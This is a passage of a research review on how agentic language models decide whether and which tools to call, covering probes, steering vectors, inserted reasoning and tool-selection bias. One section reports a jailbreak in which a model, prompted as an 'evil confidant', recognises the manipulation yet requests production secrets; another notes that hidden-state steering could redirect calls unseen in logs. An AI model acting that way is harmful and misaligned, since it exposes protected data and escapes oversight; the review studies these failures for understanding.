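Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, intervened much more narrowly, in Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. In this mode any tool call starts at the first generated token, so the network has to choose at the end of the prompt. They found that a single verb can determine the choice in coding tasks. The model tends to call the tool when asked to "write" a function and to answer in text when asked to "discuss" it. They built 500 pairs of prompts that differ only in such a verb and kept only pairs in which the verb changed whether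 the model called the tool.

Copying the hidden state at layer 24 and the last token of the prompt from a "write" run into the matching "discuss" run made the model call the tool in every held-out pair. Adding the average hidden-state difference between the two kinds of run once, at that layer and token, had the same effect, and subtracting it stopped every call. In simulated telecom support conversations from τ²-bench, with thousands of tokens of history and at least 16 tools, this difference vector prevented 36.7 per cent of the calls and induced a call in 70.0 per cent of the turns where the model would have answered in text. The corresponding figures for a random vector of the same size were 1.5 and 0.0 per cent.

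This is stronger causal evidence than steering the reasoning models, because the push has a natural size and acts at one point. It also fits the results from *Why2Speak*, where a model that must answer immediately has its decision ready at the end of the prompt. But it doesn't show that a model with reasoning switched on has decided by then. In the reasoning models, a push twelve times as large, applied at every token, still left many decisions unchanged, though the two experiments used different models, layers and requests.

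Gong and colleagues also asked where the tendency to call a tool comes from. With neutral wording, the average probability of a call was about 0.85, and with verbs like "discuss" it was below 0.01. They then removed parts of the prompt one at a time and found that the model almost never called a tool without the template that shows the format of a tool call. With the template alone, the probability was close to 1 whatever the verb. The verb "write" mostly leaves this tendency in place, while "discuss" suppresses it. Part of the reason for such a call is therefore a formatting instruction, which few people would consider when asking why an agent used a tool.

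### Reasoning that changes the action

Researchers can also interfere with the written reasoning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, did this to check a method for teaching agents to recognize the better of two actions. They took 400 situations from ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text, each with one action from an expert and one alternative. They inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the alternative into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model complete only the final choice.

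The original Qwen3-8B followed the inserted argument in 81.75 per cent of cases. It chose the expert's action in 2.25 per cent, compared with 45.00 per cent when it wrote its own reasoning. The content of the reasoning can therefore almost completely determine the action. Yet when Liu and colleagues removed the reasoning, the model's accuracy barely changed, rising from 45.00 to 46.25 per cent. Its own reasoning did not improve its accuracy, although removing it may have made some choices right and others wrong, with little net effect.

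After the training, the model followed the wrong argument in only 28.25 per cent of cases, and removing its own reasoning lowered its accuracy from 86.50 to 80.75 per cent. Training therefore affects how strongly the text controls the action, and two versions of the same model can differ widely. Inserting an argument is also an artificial disturbance, like adding a steering vector, so the result shows that written reasoning can cause an action, but not how often the model's own reasoning does.

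Requiring a model to reason first can also change its actions, so turning reasoning on to inspect an agent may alter the behaviour being inspected. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that requiring reasoning lowered tool-calling scores from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, the original model without reasoning spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that figure fell to 23.2 per cent, but the share of moments when it should have spoken and didn't rose from 2.6 to 57.9 per cent.

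This complicates experiments that cut the reasoning short. When Mendi and Bent stopped it halfway, 27.7 per cent of decisions changed, but when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3 per cent changed. Much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format, which pushed the model back towards speaking all the time. The real first half of the reasoning kept 12.6 percentage points more decisions in place than the filler, which is a better estimate of what its content contributed. This effect is modest, but far larger than chance would produce.

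*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports results that at first seem to contradict the ALFWorld experiment. Khanzadeh had a GPT-4o agent answer questions, then replaced the first step of its reasoning with a contradictory one and let it continue from there. A second model judged the final answer to be the same in 92 per cent of cases for general knowledge and 96 per cent for science, but only 20 per cent for mathematics. In one case, the new first step denied that humans cause climate change, yet the final answer was nearly identical to the original.

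Khanzadeh calls such reasoning theatre, and for well-known facts it may be. But he also notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original answer. In those cases the later text may have corrected the error, as written reasoning is supposed to do. In the ALFWorld test, the model could not correct itself, because it could only complete the choice. The audit also involved no tool calls, and its size is unclear, since Khanzadeh gives 500 queries in one place and 30 reasoning traces in another.

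Changing the written reasoning makes little difference on factual questions, where the model can get the answer from the prompt and its training alone. It matters more in mathematics, where the model keeps intermediate results in the reasoning and a false one leads to a false answer. The difference between obvious and unclear tool calls is similar. In the refund run, a model hardly needs to reason before calling find_user, because a complaint without an order number leaves little else to do. But a written comparison of dates could affect whether it refunds a kettle forty-five days after delivery. Nobody has shown this for a shop agent, though, and a single figure for the influence of reasoning on tool calls would hide such differences.

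### Reasons written into the call

Some developers have the model give its reason for a tool call within the call. *Explainable AI Agents* (Tzolov, 2025) presents a feature of Spring AI, a Java framework for AI applications, that adds fields to the description of any tool. For example, a developer can add a field called innerThought, which the model must fill in with its step-by-step reasoning for the call. The framework passes this text to the developer's log and can remove it before the tool runs. According to Tzolov, this shows developers "why an LLM makes decisions—not just what decisions it makes".

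The same network writes the innerThought text and the other arguments. In Tzolov's example, a user wants to know what to wear in Amsterdam, and the model calls a weather tool. It writes the location, "Amsterdam", before the thought that it needs the current weather to suggest clothes. Since the model generates text from left to right, the words of this explanation cannot have influenced the location. They also cannot have influenced the choice of tool in formats where the function name comes before its arguments.

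A developer could put the reason first among the arguments. The reason would then be in the model's context when it writes the location, and could influence that choice, as the inserted arguments influenced choices in ALFWorld. The model would still write the tool's name before the reason. For the reasoning to affect whether the model calls a tool at all, the developer has to make the model write it before the call begins, which may change how often the model calls tools.

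Tzolov recommends storing some of the added fields in the agent's long-term memory, where later prompts can draw on them. An explanation that didn't influence one call may therefore influence a later one, even if it was wrong.

Reason fields are still useful because they contain claims that someone can check. If issue_refund came with the reason "delivered twelve days ago, within the thirty-day limit", the shop could check the twelve days against the result of get_order and the thirty against its policy, and would have good grounds to stop the payment if the statement was false. But even a true statement would not show whether the network compared the dates or responded to the word "refund" and wrote a suitable sentence afterwards.

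Running the agent several times with the later delivery date can help tell these apart. If the agent now offers store credit and cites the date, the stated reason at least varies with the choice. If it still issues a refund but writes in the field that the customer reported the damage promptly, it has given a new reason for the same call. The shop should also run the agent without the field, in case asking for a reason changes which tool it calls.

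## Mismatch between the need a model registers and the call it makes

An agent that has to work out 34 × 75 can multiply the numbers itself or call a calculator. The better choice depends on whether the model can reliably get 2,550 on its own. Probes and steering vectors for the call do not show whether a model calls the calculator because it would otherwise get the answer wrong.

### Need measured by failure

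*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, May 2026) defines the need for a tool separately for each model. The researchers ask the model a question ten times without any tool, with some randomness in its answers. If at least one answer is wrong, they count the tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then ask again with the tool available and note whether the model calls it.

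The study tested two Qwen and two Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models could use a calculator on 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Qwen3-8B's arithmetic results were as follows.

| | Called the calculator | Answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Needed it | 438 | 140 |
| Did not need it | 1,526 | 1,896 |

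Across 4,000 problems, the model missed 140 necessary calls and made 1,526 unnecessary ones, a mismatch of 41.7 per cent. Its calls still followed need to some extent, because it called the calculator for 76 per cent of the problems that required it and 45 per cent of the others. Llama-3.2-3B erred the other way, with 1,559 missed calls and 600 unnecessary ones. Across the four models, the mismatch ranged from 26.5 to 54.0 per cent on arithmetic and from 30.8 to 41.8 per cent on TruthfulQA. Qwen3-8B made more unnecessary calls than it missed necessary ones on arithmetic, but the reverse was true on TruthfulQA, so a general eagerness to call tools cannot explain the mismatch.

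The definition is strict. If a model solves a problem 95 per cent of the time, its chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The problem therefore has about a 40 per cent chance of being labelled as needing the calculator, and another ten runs could change the label. The definition also ignores whether the tool would have helped and whether an unnecessary call does any harm. Using a calculator for 21 + 59 wastes a little time and presumably gives the right answer, so it is a mistake only if the user wants to save calls.

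### Two probes and the angle between them

Cheng and colleagues trained two logistic probes on the same hidden states, taken from every layer at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. One probe predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether the model called it. Because the classes are uneven, they graded the probes by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The call probe scored above 0.4 almost everywhere. The need probe did so in much of the middle and late layers on arithmetic, but only in small areas on TruthfulQA. In a check on Llama-3.1-70B, the need probe reached 0.4 at 86 per cent of the positions tested for arithmetic and 40 per cent for TruthfulQA.

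Each probe has a weight vector that points from "no" to "yes". The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how far they agree:

cos θ = (**w**_need · **w**_call) / (|**w**_need| |**w**_call|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In some middle layers of the Qwen models, the two directions were partly aligned for arithmetic. At the last token in the late layers, where the network determines how its reply begins, they were nearly at right angles. In the last layer of the 70B model, the cosine was −0.018 for arithmetic (91.0 degrees) and 0.026 for TruthfulQA (88.5 degrees).

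Cheng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to this angle, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The 70B model's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero, so one would expect a near-right angle if the probes had simply picked up different things. Directions at right angles can also carry related information. On a coast that runs from south-west to north-east, towns further north are also further east, although north and east are at right angles. In the table for Qwen3-8B, need and call agree poorly, with a Matthews coefficient of only 0.22, so two probes trained on such different labels would be unlikely to point the same way.

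### From recognition to action

To locate the errors, Cheng and colleagues used the need probe at the last token and last layer as a stand-in for the model's recognition of its need. If the probe is wrong and the call agrees with it, they place the error in recognition. If the probe is right and the model does the opposite, they place the error between recognition and action. The second kind was far more common in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on both datasets. It also occurred when the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so the researchers conclude that uncertainty about the need was not the cause. However, these outputs reflect the probe's certainty, which may differ from the model's.

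The need probe then controlled the call on questions outside its training set. If the probe predicted a need, the software forced the token that opens a tool call, and otherwise it blocked that token. The table gives the percentage of mismatches. The last column adds what the mismatch would be if the model never called a tool, calculated from the counts for the full datasets.

| Model and dataset | Model decides | Need probe decides | No calls at all |
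|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.58 | 9.42 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.49 | 19.92 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.83 | 14.75 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.66 | 15.85 | 27.9 |

The fall from 41.58 to 9.42 per cent is less impressive when compared with the last column. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for only 578 of the 4,000 problems, so taking it away would remove most of the mismatch without reading any hidden states. The arithmetic result for Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence, because that model mostly failed to call the calculator when it should have, and removing it would have slightly increased the mismatch.

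Since the probe now makes every decision, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. If this is the same probe as in the tracing, the figures allow a rough check on where the errors arise. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B was wrong in 41.58 per cent of cases and the probe in 9.42 per cent. The probe must therefore have been right in at least 32 of those 42 percentage points, or about three quarters of the model's errors. On TruthfulQA, the same subtraction shows only that the probe was right in at least about a third of Qwen3-8B's errors and 45 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's. The true shares may be higher, but the evidence that recognition is mostly sound is stronger for arithmetic than for facts.

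A lower mismatch can also hide new errors. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered the tool decisions of small models and tracked each decision separately. In Phi-3.5-mini, one intervention corrected 55 more decisions than it spoiled, but it spoiled 52 of the 93 previously correct decisions it acted on.

### A second benchmark and a failed format

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, also appeared in May 2026 and makes the stronger claim in its title. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 small environments in which a model may calculate, look up facts or trace a procedure. Easy questions ask for the capital of France or the output of a one-line program. Hard ones involve numbers in the trillions or invented entities that no model can have seen in training. The researchers had each model answer without tools and labelled a task as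 needing a tool if the model failed.

The probe combines the hidden states of all layers at the last token of the prompt. Trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250 others, it reached an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The models' calls were much less discriminating. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks.

Sun and colleagues consider the Llama models the most striking evidence for unused knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent when it had to reason first, because it made almost no valid calls, compared with 3,708 with the ordinary prompt. The need probe for the same model has an AUROC of 0.93. Sun and colleagues write that the model was "entirely unable to express" the need during generation, but they also report that it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a call that the software could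 run. In those cases, at least, the model did express the need. It then failed to put the call in the required format, and an auditor could see that in the record without a probe.

Sun and colleagues also used their probe to influence the model. They started the reply with either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a sentence stating that a tool was needed, depending on the probe's prediction, and let the model continue. Averaged over the six models, this reduced calls by 38 per cent and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 9.8 points, and its output often did not follow the inserted sentence.

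It is still unclear whether these probes detect a model's own need or surface cues in the task. A long multiplication looks harder than a short sum, and a question about "Taskforce Nimbus-73" looks like something to search for, whichever model is used. Cheng and colleagues suggest that need is easier to detect on arithmetic because the difficulty shows in the expression itself. Sun and colleagues compared their need probe with one trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, about 0.46 per task, answers were 84.8 per cent correct with the need probe and 82.2 per cent with the difficulty probe. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out surface cues. Neither paper compares its probe with a classifier given only the text, as Mendi and Bent did for their speaking agent.

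### Risks named before a forbidden call

Sometimes the mismatch is visible in the text. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) used manipulative prompts to ask six models for protected data, such as patient records, that their tools could access. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to play an "evil confidant". In its reasoning, the model identified this as an attempt to get around its safety guidelines and wrote that it should not help. It then proposed to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four production secrets, including a database password.

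A keyword classifier found a similar pattern in 222 of 254 runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira call this part of their analysis exploratory, and nobody checked the classifier against human labels. Besides a warning, the text in the example gives a reason why the call would be acceptable, and in that run the access controls did block the request. The text alone cannot show whether this argument led to the call.

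Even with instructions to check authorization first, the six models together produced 219 cases with both a forbidden call and a refusal. These cases do not show that a model recognized the risk before it acted, because the scored refusal comes from the final message, after all the calls. The model may have fetched the data, recognized the problem only then, and declined to pass it on.

### Whether the model knows

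The signal that a tool is needed is present in the model's own hidden state before the reply begins, and the labels describe that particular model's failures. This is the best argument that the model knows when it needs a tool. Its stated judgments are much less accurate. When Cheng and colleagues asked models whether a tool was necessary before they chose whether to call one, the yes-or-no answers had a Matthews coefficient between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B answered no to every TruthfulQA question. Yet the models mostly acted on their answers. Qwen3-8B went against its own answer on only 2 per cent of the arithmetic problems, although being asked changed its choice on 49 per cent of them. The stated judgment therefore influenced the call, while the more accurate hidden-state signal was available only to the researchers.

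The information comes from a probe trained on the outcomes of ten runs per question, which the model never sees. Extracting information from a model this way doesn't show that the model knows it. "Knows but fails to act" is a better description than "contains information that someone else can extract" only if the information affects the network's computation.

In small networks, probes can read information that the model barely uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined a model trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, a measure of distance, and the last open bracket from its hidden states. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, while blocking the model's attention to the last open bracket ruined it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image model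 that counts objects. A probe could read the count from hidden states in the last layers, but those states no longer influenced the answer. States in the middle layers did influence it, although probes read the count from them poorly. A weak probe result, such as the one for need on TruthfulQA, therefore doesn't show that the information plays no role.

Cheng and colleagues tested the call probe causally by pushing the hidden state along its direction, which corrected between 66 and 100 per cent of the wrong decisions, depending on the model, the dataset and the kind of error. They did not try this with the need probe, because no output faithfully shows what a model recognizes, and they concede that its result is only a correlation. But the call is an output, so an experimenter could test whether it depends on the need signal. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language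 Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a suitable method by Elazar and colleagues, which removes the direction a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. If Qwen3-8B then called the calculator as often for easy problems as for hard ones, the need signal would have been influencing its calls, but too weakly.

There is some evidence that a prompt's wording also influences tool calls. In Gong and colleagues' prompt pairs, changing one verb changes the call, though presumably not the model's need for the tool. Inside Qwen3-8B, verbs such as "discuss" activate features that the researchers interpret as signalling that a tool is unnecessary. This signal concerns what the user seems to want, whereas the need probe is trained on what the model can do. A model could respond correctly to what the user seems to want and still call a calculator for 21 + 59.

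## Choosing among tools: reading and changing the choice inside the model

Once a model has started a tool call, it has to name one of the tools in its prompt. The record contains the list and the name, but it may not show how the model chose. Suppose that for each complaint the harness sorts the shop's five tools by how well their descriptions match the customer's message. In a log of 40 calls, the best-fitting tool came first in the list 38 times. A model that picks the best fit and a model that picks whatever comes first would make the same call in those 38 cases, so only the other two calls can distinguish them. Even if both of these went to the best-fitting tool, the model might still have a strong habit of picking the first one. A model that picks the first tool seven times out of ten when the two rules disagree would go against this habit in both calls 9 per cent of the time (0.3 ×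 0.3).

An engineer can solve this by shuffling the list. With five tools in random order, the best fit comes first in only a fifth of the calls, so in 40 new calls the two rules disagree about 32 times:

40 × (1 − 1/5) = 32

A model that chooses by fit will then name the best tool every time, while one that chooses by position will name it about 8 times.

### Equivalent tools

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how models choose among tools that would all work. They took APIs, which let programs use online services, from the marketplace RapidAPI and formed ten groups of five, with all the APIs in a group doing the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five could answer, and the researchers checked them by hand. They gave every request to seven models five times, rotating the list so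 that each API came first once. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, wrote a short chain of thought and then made at most one call.

The measure of bias compares the shares of the five APIs, P_1 to P_5, with an even split:

δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/5|

The score is 0 if the model uses all five options equally often and 0.8 if it always uses the same one. The researchers calculated it once for the APIs and once for the five positions in the list. Because the APIs rotate through the positions, a model that always picks the same API scores 0.8 for APIs and 0 for positions, while a model that always picks the first in the list scores 0 for APIs and 0.8 for positions.

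| Model | Bias towards particular APIs | Bias towards list positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

Within a group of APIs, usually only one of the two biases was strong. Position mattered most where no API clearly dominated. Five of the seven models mostly favoured the same APIs, so the preferences are not random quirks of individual models.

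Blankenstein and colleagues then edited the tools' names and descriptions. Replacing the most popular API's description with random text shifted about 42 per cent of Gemini's choices, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular APIs shifted about 34 per cent. Changing only the names had smaller and less regular effects. Swapping the descriptions reversed the two APIs' popularity in one group but changed almost nothing in another.

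The descriptions therefore influence the choice, but the researchers could not determine which properties of the descriptions matter. They tried to predict each API's share from seven features, including its age, the length of its description and how close the description was in meaning to the requests. Closeness in meaning was the best predictor, but all seven features together explained only from 14 per cent of the variation (for GPT-4.1 mini) to 39 per cent (for ToolLLaMA). With 50 APIs, seven unrelated features would explain about 14 per cent by chance, so the GPT-4.1 mini result may be due to chance alone. When the researchers scrambled the descriptions and parameters of all five APIs, Gemini's choices became more uneven, even though the text then contained almost no basis for a preference.

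Some of these preferences may come from training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification API. That API's share of calls rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent on the same prompts. An auditor could not find this cause in the record, which does not include the training text. The models' written reasoning did not help much either, since on a first inspection it often gave no reason for choosing one API over the others.

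Blankenstein and colleagues also tested a remedy that takes the final choice away from the network. A smaller model lists the APIs that can handle the request, and ordinary software picks one at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average of the two biases fell from 0.380 to 0.094. If the software logs its random draw, an auditor can see why it picked that API from the shortlist, but a network still produces the shortlist.

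### One vector for each tool

Wu and colleagues looked for the model's choice of tool in its hidden states. In their main experiments, the prompt contains the list of tools, the request and the opening of a tool call, so the model's next token begins a tool name. The prompt therefore settles whether the model calls a tool, which is the decision Gong and colleagues steered.

For each tool, the researchers take two or three requests that call for it, record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and average:

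**t**_i = (1/n) Σ_j **h**_i^(j)

The result is the "tool vector" of tool i. To read which tool a new request needs, they pick the tool whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the request's hidden state. To steer from tool a to tool b, they add the steering vector **t**_b − **t**_a once, at the last token of the prompt. The strength α is mostly 0.7, far below the strengths used to steer reasoning models towards a call.

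In a two-dimensional example, the shop's issue_refund tool might have the vector (3, 1) and its issue_credit tool (1, 3). A new complaint produces the state (2.5, 1.5). Its cosine similarity is 0.98 with the refund vector and 0.76 with the credit vector, so the reading is "refund". Adding 0.7 times the direction from refund to credit, (−2, 2), moves the state to (1.1, 2.9). The cosines are now 0.63 with refund and almost 1.00 with credit, and if the method works, the model writes issue_credit.

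Reading a model's internal state alone shows little about its choice of tool. On single requests from the Berkeley collection (BFCL), the closest tool vector was the right one in 53 to 74 per cent of cases for three instruction-tuned models. The text encoder that saw only the request was right in 81 per cent. The tuned models named the right tool in 90 to 95 per cent, so the reading missed many requests that the models handled correctly.

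The results for base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, support the same conclusion. Four of them named the right tool in only 2 to 10 per cent of cases, yet the right tool could be read from their hidden states in 61 to 82 per cent. The label read from the hidden states can therefore hardly be the model's choice, and more likely reflects what the request is about.

To compare tools within a single topic, Wu and colleagues recorded hidden states during simulated conversations with an airline's customers, just before the model named a tool. A probe predicted the tool in 61 to 89 per cent of cases for five models, at least 32 percentage points better than always guessing the most frequent tool. It was equally accurate when the researchers replaced the tool names with arbitrary labels and changed the labels between training and testing. Neither the broad topic nor a particular name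 can explain this accuracy. However, the controls used shuffled labels and random numbers, so the text of the conversation may still have revealed the tool.

### Switching the call

Wu and colleagues tested steering on 15 invented tools, such as get_weather, calculate and send_email, which gives 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a different target tool. They built the steering vectors from two requests per tool and tested them on a third. In eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the steered model wrote the target's full name in 56 to 78 per cent of the pairs. Without steering, it did so in at most about 1 per cent. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three of the 210 pairs in the models tested with them.

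The upper end of this range reflects the tools' names more than the models. The main test adds the vector at the last layer, where it can affect only the first token the model writes. Four of the tool names begin with "get". If the push makes the model write "get", the model completes the name as it would have done anyway, so a request for the weather still ends in get_weather. The 11 other tools are reachable from all 14 starting points, and each of these 11, as a starting point, can reach at most one "get" tool:

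11 × 14 + 11 = 165

That is 79 per cent of 210, and the three best models switched 161 to 163 pairs.

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, gave a range of 77 to 100 per cent, probably because it used a looser way of counting. The September revision reports the same range for a smaller test of 30 pairs, which counted a switch as soon as the first five characters of the target's name appeared in the output. By that rule, send_email counts as a hit when the target is send_message. The revision also explains that the original software labelled this count "exact". On the 210 pairs, the same Gemma 3 12B outputs score 100 per cent if only the first token has to match and 73 per cent if the full name does. Only the full-name score is relevant for an agent that sends messages or pays out money.

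Steering was less reliable with real APIs. In the same eight models, it reached the target in 47 to 77 per cent of pairs for the airline, 10 to 77 per cent for a retailer and 23 to 37 per cent for ToolBench, a collection of APIs from RapidAPI. Each test had only 30 pairs and reused the requests from which the vectors were built. When three of the models received newly worded requests, steering still reached the target in 6 to 19 of 30 pairs, compared with 0 or 1 for random vectors.

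The ToolBench list has three APIs in each of five fields, such as finance, and the three names in a field begin with the same token. Steering usually moved the call to the right field, but to the right API in only about a third of cases. A vector built from the averages of whole fields succeeded and failed in the same cases. Steering never worked between two APIs in the same field.

Steering also fails when two tools mean nearly the same thing, because their vectors are almost parallel and subtracting one from the other leaves only a small vector to steer with. Steering from send_email to send_message failed in all 12 trials on three models. It worked more often with tools that were similar but not nearly synonymous. On MetaTool, a benchmark with ten similar candidates per request, it switched 64 to 68 per cent of calls, though it succeeded less often for the most similar pairs. The equivalent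 APIs in *BiasBusters* are close to synonyms, so tool vectors would probably reveal little about why a model prefers one weather service to another.

After a successful switch, the model often fits the arguments to the new tool. When steered from the alarm tool to the stock-price tool, Gemma 3 4B responded to "Set alarm for 7am" with a call for Apple's share price. Models adapted the arguments about as well when the researchers wrote the new tool's name into the prompt, so the name alone can explain the adaptation. An ordinary record would show the steered call as a correctly formatted request for a share price, with no sign of the steering. Wu and colleagues warn that an operator with access to the hidden states could redirect calls this way unnoticed.

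### What the steering direction changes

A push near the last layer may simply raise the score of the target tool's name. To check for this, Wu and colleagues built an "output direction" from the weights that turn the hidden state into scores for the first tokens of the two tool names. They then compared pushes of equal length along the output direction and the steering direction. They also removed the steering direction's component along the output direction and scaled the remainder back to the original length. The table shows how many of 210 pairs each push switched after the researchers renamed the tools so that no two names began with the same token.

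| Model and layer | Steering direction | Output direction | Steering direction without the output part | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 108 | 37 | 101 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 187 | 210 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 24 | 123 | 69 | 103 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, last layer | 188 | 210 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 63 | 9 | 60 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last layer | 165 | 210 | 1 | 1 |

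At the last layer, steering works by raising the tool name's score. The output direction switches every pair there, and the steering direction does almost nothing once its output part is removed. Between 50 and 70 per cent of the way through the network, the steering direction switches more pairs than the output direction, and removing its output part makes little difference. At that depth, it must change something that later layers turn into a tool name. The researchers picked these middle layers because the difference was largest there, but the steering direction also switched more pairs at the same layers in tests on other requests.

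The vector may still not represent a choice of tool. Wu and colleagues built it from requests that differ in both subject and the tool they need. If steering in the middle of the network replaces "weather" with "stocks", the later layers may pick the stock tool as if the user had asked about stocks. The airline test reduces this worry, since steering between airline-specific tools still switched 52 per cent of pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44 per cent in Qwen3-4B. But those results came from last-layer steering, and a request to cancel a booking also differs in content from a request to change one.

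Requests that fit several tools are another useful test of steering. "How much will my vacation cost?" could justify using a calculator, a currency converter, a flight booking tool or a search, and steering moved Gemma 3 4B to each of the four. Across the eight models, steering succeeded in 64 to 80 per cent of 15 to 19 such trials. But the vectors still came from requests that clearly fit one tool. A stricter experiment would build them from runs in which the model received the same request and picked different tools, as happened when Blankenstein and colleagues rotated the list of tools. The averages for the two tools would then differ much less in subject, although the order of the list would also have to be balanced.

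Wu and colleagues also used activation patching on pairs of requests that lead to different tools. They copied the difference between the two hidden states from one run into the other, either in full or only the part along the steering direction. The part along the steering direction produced 30 to 84 per cent of the full difference's effect at the 29 layers, across five models, where that effect was clear. Random directions produced far less. The rest of the difference also had an effect, so the steering direction captures only part of what separates the two choices.

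The researchers also looked for the components that carry the choice. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The researchers patched one component at a time, using a request for another tool, and measured how the score of the original tool's name changed. In Gemma 3 4B, two heads near the middle of the network mattered most. The strongest head accounted for about 9 per cent of the summed effect of all 272 heads. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest of 1,152 heads accounted for less than 2 per cent, and the best feed-forward blocks mattered about as much as the best heads.

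Replacing the output of all the attention heads in one layer had a larger effect. Doing this at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through either network, closed roughly 40 per cent of the gap between the two tools' scores. This suggests that attention brings much of the relevant information to the last token at that depth. It does not identify the complete computation, and Wu and colleagues say that how the model arrives at its preference is an open question.

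The researchers steered models only on single requests, never in the middle of a task, when the prompt also contains earlier calls and results. They did test the reading in a loop, on 20 airline tasks, by replacing the model's tool choice with the tool whose vector was closest. Task success changed by −30 to +5 percentage points across five models, so the reading was mostly a worse guide than the model's own choice.

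### Warnings of wrong calls

Tool vectors can also help detect a possible mistake before the model writes the call. In the two-dimensional example, the refund vector was ahead by a gap of 0.98 − 0.76 = 0.22. A complaint halfway between the two vectors has a gap near zero. Wu and colleagues tested four models on BFCL, excluding responses without a readable call, and found that wrong calls tend to have smaller gaps.

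| Model | Wrong calls | AUROC of the gap | AUROC of first-token confidence | AUROC of full-name confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

First-token confidence is the margin between the two most likely candidates when the model starts writing a tool's name. The gap was clearly better than this measure for three models, but for Qwen3-4B the difference could be chance. Full-name confidence compares the probabilities of the complete names and did about as well as the gap. It also comes from the model's output, so an operator can use it without reading hidden states. However, scoring all the names takes more than twice as long as processing the prompt, while computing the gap takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

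With so few errors, these figures are imprecise. Gemma 3 12B made 13 wrong calls, so moving just one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by a thirteenth, or about 0.08. The researchers therefore did not set a threshold for an alarm. A small gap shows only that the request resembles the examples for two tools about equally, not why the model made the call.

### Sparse features and cause

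A tool vector mixes everything that distinguishes one tool's requests from another's. Sparse autoencoders are small networks designed to separate such mixtures. They rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers then label a feature based on the texts that activate it, using a description such as "needs current information".

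*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) applies this method to agents. It examines which features, read immediately before each action, indicate that the model needs a tool or that a call is risky, and whether they reveal missed and unnecessary calls more clearly than the logs do. An auditor might learn more from a labeled active feature than from a probe's score alone. But an active feature, like a successful probe, does not show that the model uses the information.

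This caution is warranted because a model can have many features that distinguish the tools without being able to choose between them. In the base version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, Wu and colleagues counted 77 features at one layer that each responded to exactly one of the 15 tools, compared with 16 in the instruction-tuned version. Both versions named the right tool only as often as guessing would, and steering failed in both.

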